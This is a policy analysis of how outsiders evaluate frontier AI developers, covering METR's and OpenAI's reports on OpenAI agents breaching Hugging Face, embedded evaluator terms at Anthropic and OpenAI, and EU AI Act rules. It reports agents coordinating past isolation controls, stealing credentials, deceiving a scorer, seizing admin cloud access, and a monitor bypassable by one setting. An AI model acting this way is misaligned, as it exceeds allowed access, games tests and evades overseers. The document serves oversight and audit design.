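OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report covers the events before and after the attack, while METR's 91-page report concentrates on how the agents worked together. The two reports agree on the main dates, on the message board, and on the internal research model as the main source of the attack. Their agreement counts for less than agreement between two separate inquiries would, because OpenAI supplied METR's evidence and drew on METR's work for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims.

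The two accounts differ in some details. OpenAI states that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, while Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found two working credentials that day. They may be counting different things, and a regulator could settle this by asking both for the underlying record. The accounts also differ in emphasis when they describe the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation tasks, a description broad enough to include both stealing solutions and deceiving the scorer.

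OpenAI's report is the main source on several subjects outside METR's scope. It discloses that agents had been using message boards since May, and that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An overseer can give these admissions some weight even without outside confirmation, because OpenAI had little reason to invent them, though it may have left out worse ones.

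Claims that favour OpenAI need more checking. OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its customers' data, and that the safeguards on its public products would have detected that the agents' behaviour was unsafe. METR thought one set of these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help validate its key findings. A regulator could ask for the advisers' reports and check which findings they examined.

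Hugging Face has the main records that did not pass through OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack. These records can help establish what the agents did on its servers, and they support METR's finding that the agents lost access on 13 July. But they cannot show why the agents acted or how many took part in planning, and Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible.

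In July, METR had called for independent investigations into how such motives arise from a model's training and use, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive has since promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

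A court or regulator deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions could use METR's report to establish that hundreds of agents worked together for days despite controls meant to isolate them. It would need other evidence to decide whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. The most useful evidence would be the June alert, the messages between the staff who handled it, and OpenAI's reasons for restarting the tests on 7 July, two days after it had found signs that agents had taken control of one of its internal systems.

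## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could see only the records the company gave them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had largely arranged such access for six METR staff, while OpenAI had agreed to narrower pilots with four organisations.

### How the arrangements began

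METR did the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. One was that the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid all monitoring by changing a single setting. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator who could only send the model questions would probably not have found them.

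In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access. The team would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents.

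### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools.

A Ukrainian news report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models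 are built. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. An overseer should therefore not assume that a report from either one is based on the same access METR had.

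### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, divides the work among four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
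- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for within the chosen training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage subversion and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

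Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in particular detail. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
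|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's tests detect bad behaviour |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
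| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce's staff will test at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but may publish results only on released models. A regulator who reads only the public report will therefore learn nothing about the internal model, even if it turns out to be deceptive. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so it will be much better able than the regulator to rely on Transluce's work.

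The committee also helps settle disputes. Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. It can also go directly to the committee, bypassing the managers whose work it is assessing, though the committee still belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report comes out. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But a board that approves a model during the delay needs the findings before the public does. Transluce's announcement includes no limit on how long OpenAI may take to review the report and no information about who can end the pilot early.

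### Who may talk to the evaluators

Critics of OpenAI's pilots objected mainly to the limits on contact with its staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

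A company that chooses which employees may speak to an evaluator could leave out the people who know about a serious problem. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees know about one, and the company approves 50 employees to speak to the evaluator. If it picks the 50 at random, there is only a 23% chance that they include any of the five. In practice it would choose people who work on the subject, which should improve the odds, but it could also leave out a known critic. If anyone can approach the evaluator in confidence, the five can come forward themselves.

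Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes. But an employee's account is often most useful when it contradicts the company's official position, which is also when OpenAI is least likely to confirm it.

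OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's description and the critics' objections can both be right, because an evaluator can have deep access to a narrow subject. But the pilots do not yet fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

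### The dispute over publication

The companies' control over what evaluators publish has varied between reports. METR (2026) disclosed in a note on its independence that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 13 October, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it would not be able to veto METR's reports.

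A developer's power to veto a review does not always change the review. METR agreed to review part of Anthropic's August risk report before the new terms existed, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to only minor changes. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, so Anthropic had little to redact.

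METR saw far more when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. An overseer should therefore check the terms given in each report rather than assume the announced ones applied.

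Anthropic's reason is plausible, because describing how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers cannot check whether another expert would have drawn a different conclusion from it, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

The same work shows how readers can benefit from an evaluator who sees the private documents. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators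 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was confident it was below the line, and the company lacked that confidence. Someone who had seen only the public version could not have known this.

METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

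### Money and other ties

Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator's independence include owning no shares in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI meet these criteria to different degrees.

METR is funded mainly by donations, and took nothing for the Hugging Face inquiry except free use of OpenAI's models. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for their pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but they could also let OpenAI exclude a tough investigator.

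Apollo Research also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so an overseer should ask whether any developer Apollo assesses is a customer. Accenture helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models under a commercial partnership. Accenture could lose income from that work if it published a damaging report, which is a self-interest threat under the audit rules.

Goodfire's position is different again because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if it helps to correct a training run and later assesses the resulting model, it will be reviewing its own work. OpenAI's safety managers can still use it as their own specialist, but a regulator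 should treat its findings much like information from OpenAI.

A dispute in early 2025 showed why overseers need to know about such ties before they see the results. The research group Epoch AI had created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the project. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that it was involved.

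Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check this. It acknowledged that it should have been more open, but said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own test, and that the two tests used different versions of the model and the problem set.

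Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, but the secrecy did damage because people who read the first result had no reason to ask who had paid for the test or who had seen the answers. Transluce has avoided this problem by publishing its terms before starting work.

Personal ties are harder to measure than payments. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience is useful because people who have built advanced models know where to look for problems. Under the audit rules, however, close relationships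 would count as a familiarity threat.

Future jobs may matter more than past ones, because someone at an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. An overseer could also ask each evaluator how many of its staff joined from a developer in the past two years, how many left for one, and whether any of them worked on the assessment.

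### Who can end the access

Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer depends on it for access. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up their arrangements voluntarily, and Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The danger is similar to the one at Brumadinho, where the engineers feared that Vale would replace them, except that METR would lose access instead of a fee.

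METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings, including its doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold. But worry about future invitations affected the wording of its Hugging Face report, and could also affect what it writes about Anthropic.

A developer that ended an evaluator's access would face questions about why. It would face fewer if it let a pilot expire and chose a different evaluator for the next one. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI, so OpenAI will know what the first pilot found when it decides whether to continue. If an evaluator does not return, an overseer should ask why.

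OpenAI uses four organisations but still has this problem, because they mostly examine different subjects. If Transluce left, no other evaluator would necessarily take over its review. OpenAI would find it harder to hide a bad result by dropping one evaluator if all four examined the same question.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners American regulators place inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps a continuous presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets, according to Charnock and colleagues. Like these examiners, METR's team works on site and gets to know one company's systems over a long period.

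Bank examiners differ from METR mainly in legal power. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its concerns and recommend changes. Payment matters less to the comparison than one might expect, because banks pay fees that fund the Comptroller's office. Banks can sometimes escape a strict supervisor by changing the type of licence they hold. The mortgage lender Countrywide changed its licence in 2007 and came under an agency with a reputation for leniency. METR is freer than an examiner to publish what it finds, since bank examination reports are confidential.

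Examiners can grow too close to a bank even when they have legal power over it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, partly because they believed a friendly manner would get them more information. Embedded evaluators face a stronger temptation to defer because they have no legal right to the information.

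Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with colleagues and supervisors. Reporters published parts of the recordings in 2014. Segarra said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her finding was correct.

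These accounts come from one institution, and broader research gives a more mixed picture. In a 2014 paper, Sumit Agarwal and three other economists studied federal and state regulators who took turns examining the same banks. They found that federal regulators lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state regulators did. But they found no evidence that state regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy explained more of the gap.

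Examiners can also lose influence when their own agency changes its policy. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assignments and making them wait before they join a developer they have assessed. American law requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. Rotation is harder for a small organisation, because each new person has to learn the developer's systems and there may be few qualified replacements. Alternatively, members of the evaluator's staff who are not embedded at the developer could regularly review the embedded team's findings. METR could do this without Anthropic's permission,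 as long as the reviewers could see enough of the evidence.

### Proposed standards for embedded work

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for credible assessments. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and refuse any payment that depends on the result. Transluce will use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of its pilot, which should help readers compare the pilot with later ones.

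Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out fuller terms:

- Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request.
- Assessments should be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
- Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control over it.
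- Developers should be able to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator should disclose whether the redactions matter to its conclusions.
- A senior employee should be accountable for the developer's response, and the developer should publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting the first two terms. OpenAI's pilots fall short on both, since those of known length last between six weeks and four months, and OpenAI chooses much of the material. Transluce has editorial control and can disclose when redactions have affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish anything about internal-only models. Charnock and colleagues consider internal use a high priority because developers often give their most capable models important work before anyone outside has examined them.

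The right to disclose important redactions is valuable, but it does not replace the missing evidence. If METR reports that a conclusion depends on redacted material, a regulator knows which evidence to ask for, while the public learns only that the evidence exists. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators eventually take serious unresolved concerns to a government body, which could ask for the unredacted version if it had the legal power.

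Their paper also discusses an optional exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings and publish only the purpose and dates of the assessment. Developers might agree to more assessments with this protection. But they would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad, so an overseer who learned that a developer had used it should worry more about the model.

Strict terms also burden the developer, because continuous access takes up staff time and increases the risk that someone leaks a trade secret. Company laptops, activity logs and limits on taking files away can reduce that risk, but they also let the developer see what the evaluator is investigating. An agreement could give the logs to a security team that does not share them with the managers under assessment.

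Access alone does not guarantee a good assessment. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat because much of the evidence stays in the developer's offices.

### Placing the arrangements on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale. At the first level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and accepts much of what the company provides. At the second, the auditor has fuller access to non-public information and can check more of the company's statements. At the fourth, the auditor checks continuously and could detect a serious attempt to deceive it. The third level falls between the second and fourth, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

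OpenAI's pilots belong at the first level. They have deeper access than most earlier evaluations, but they are short, cover selected subjects and depend on material that OpenAI chooses. METR's arrangement at Anthropic could reach the second level, because its team can compare what Anthropic tells it with internal tools, documents and what ordinary employees say. This will depend on how often METR makes such comparisons and whether Anthropic refuses important requests. The arrangement cannot reach the upper levels while Anthropic runs the computers and keeps the records that METR relies on.

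Neither arrangement is a full audit as Brundage and colleagues use the term. They want auditors to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. OpenAI is right that embedded assessment has few standards so far. METR can report that a monitoring system misses certain attacks, but it has no accepted rule for how many misses are too many.

The levels describe what the evaluator could check, but someone who reads only a redacted report has to take more on trust. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could question Transluce about the complete findings and ask to see the evidence. A regulator with only the published version should first find out what OpenAI removed, then ask OpenAI for the missing parts relevant to its decision.

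## The European Union's rules for external model evaluators

Outside evaluators can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies agreed to it. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice promise to have outsiders test their most advanced models before release, with two exceptions. The EU's regulator can also demand access to a model and test it without the developer's consent.

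### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice are the most advanced models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its risks, but does not require outside testing.

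That requirement comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter describes one way to comply with Article 55, but developers may choose another (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Samwald and colleagues state that following the chapter is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

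The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, and Meta refused the same month. The drafters of the Safety and Security chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so some signatories may have no model that it covers.

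### The first months of enforcement

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, obtain access to models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its spokesman pointed this out in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

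The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

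*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It wanted to know how the companies contain and test their models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

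The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, and lawyers told reporters that its research exemption excludes testing. If they are right, the AI Office may be unable to examine the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR's investigators were also unable to run that model.

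### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model in addition to their own staff. The requirement applies separately to each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A developer may therefore need one evaluator with laboratory experience and another with computer security experience.

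The external tests are part of a full risk assessment, which the developer must complete before it puts the model on the EU market. The developer must repeat the assessment if later events, such as the addition of new tools, seriously undermine its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Before the first full assessment, the Code requires only lighter tests, which need not involve outsiders, unless the results show that more is needed. Staff may therefore use a powerful model for months before an external evaluator tests it.

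To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the particular risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- have suitable procedures for keeping information secure
- agree to protect commercial secrets, if it needs access to them

Appendix 3.4 suggests that expert team members might have a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, have designed a widely used test for it, or have worked in the field for three years. In a new field, experience in a related one can count instead, as IESBA also suggests to accountants.

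The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is otherwise free of the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions. The definition does not expressly forbid payment. A single fee might not make an evaluator dependent, but several large contracts like those TÜV SÜD had with Vale probably would. The Code sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer. It also leaves open whether an evaluator that relies on a developer for future access is operationally dependent on it.

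The developer chooses the evaluator and applies all these tests itself. It must explain its choice in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It may redact this report only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office sees much more than the public does.

### The two exceptions

A developer does not need an external evaluator for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to show that:

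- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
- it knows of no other difference that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially

The exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already had a full assessment. It should rarely cover a developer's most capable new model, because that model would normally score higher than the reference model. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

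The weakness is that no outsider needs to have tested the reference model. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 qualifies if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A later model qualifies once it has gone through the full assessment, even if its developer used the other exception and never found an evaluator.

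The quick tests also measure a model's abilities, not its tendencies. OpenAI's o3 was on the market before July 2025, even though it sometimes acted covertly in Apollo's tests. A new model could score lower than o3 on every test of ability and still deceive people more often. The developer would have to take this into account if it knew, but it might not find out without the kind of evaluation that the exception lets it skip.

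The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer must start the search early and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and must justify to the AI Office why it has no evaluator.

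The Code does not specify how large this allowance should be. A developer whose own tests put a model just below a dangerous threshold might reasonably wait for outside confirmation before releasing it, while another with the same result might add a sentence about uncertainty to its report and release the model on schedule.

A developer's search for an evaluator can also fail because of its terms. Good evaluators may not apply if the developer offers little time and insists on approving the report. The developer must explain in its Model Report why it has no evaluator, but the Code does not expressly require it to list the applicants or say why it rejected them. The AI Office should ask for both, in case they reveal a refusal like that of Miller Energy's first engineering firm.

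### Access, time and resources

A qualified evaluator can still miss a danger if it lacks what the audit rules call capability. The Code therefore requires developers to give external evaluators adequate resources:

| Resource | What the Code suggests |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Where appropriate, the model's reasoning and internal activity, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results |
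| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Support | Enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to find faults in them |

Developers must not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and the model's answers without permission, which helps to keep the test questions secret.

Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Apollo had eight working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. These cases alone do not prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 days as an example and a developer may have given other evaluators longer. A developer that opens a public call for 20 business days and then allows 20 for testing needs at least eight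 weeks, plus time to agree on a contract.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The Code sets no similar limit on publication delays for evaluators who test a model before release. The AI Office should receive any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and a description of the access they had. The evaluators can send this description to the AI Office themselves, which would let them reveal a scope limitation the developer left out.

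### Three levels of access

The Code requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what is appropriate for a given model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to fill this gap by defining three Access Levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and the time allowed.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, and basic information about training and tests | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
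| AL2 | AL1, plus the ability to train the model further, the probability of each output, and details of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to internal activity, a breakdown of the training data, and the developer's complete test reports | Whether the model hides abilities or tendencies, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

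All three levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. A clean report at AL1 gives only basic assurance, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

Evaluators with AL2 access can use the model's probabilities to detect rare dangerous answers that AL1 testing would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An AL1 evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An AL2 evaluator can write out the answer, look up how likely the model was to choose each successive word, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance of the whole answer. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check. Training the model further can also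 bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

More of one resource does not necessarily make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with complete information about the training data could still miss a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that white-box access would reveal. Detailed documents are also little help to an evaluator with only a week to read them.

The Code defines "appropriate" measures as suitable and necessary ones, whether they are best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match AL1, AL2 and AL3 to these three standards and treat AL1 as the minimum for advanced models, but they acknowledge that best practice may not be enough to comply. Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's introduction that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule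 out the risk. AL1 can seldom do that, so on this stricter reading AL2 should be the usual starting point for a powerful model.

The levels are a proposal and do not bind the AI Office. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect them to change as practice improves. They based the levels on public information from before January 2026, and some developers may have been giving more access privately. An overseer can still use the levels to describe a report's limits precisely, for instance by recording that an evaluator had AL2 access to the model but only AL1 information about the developer's tests.

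### The regulator's own evaluations

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself on two grounds (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may check whether a developer has complied with the Act if the information it has requested is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

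The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, the servers that run it, and the ability to alter its internal state during a test. It can also ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot see what the Commission is testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

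These powers exceed those of any evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI, and they would let the AI Office replicate a doubtful result. The Code makes this easier by requiring reproducible tests. The Model Report must describe how the developer ran and scored each relevant test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office could read these samples, ask for more, and repeat only the tests that came close to a threshold.

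The AI Office could find it harder to replicate an outside evaluator's work, because Article 92 gives it access to the developer's model but not to the evaluator's private questions. It would need the evaluator's help to repeat the same test. Otherwise, it would have to design its own, which would be less likely to miss the same problems.

The Commission can choose experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier work for the Commission. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

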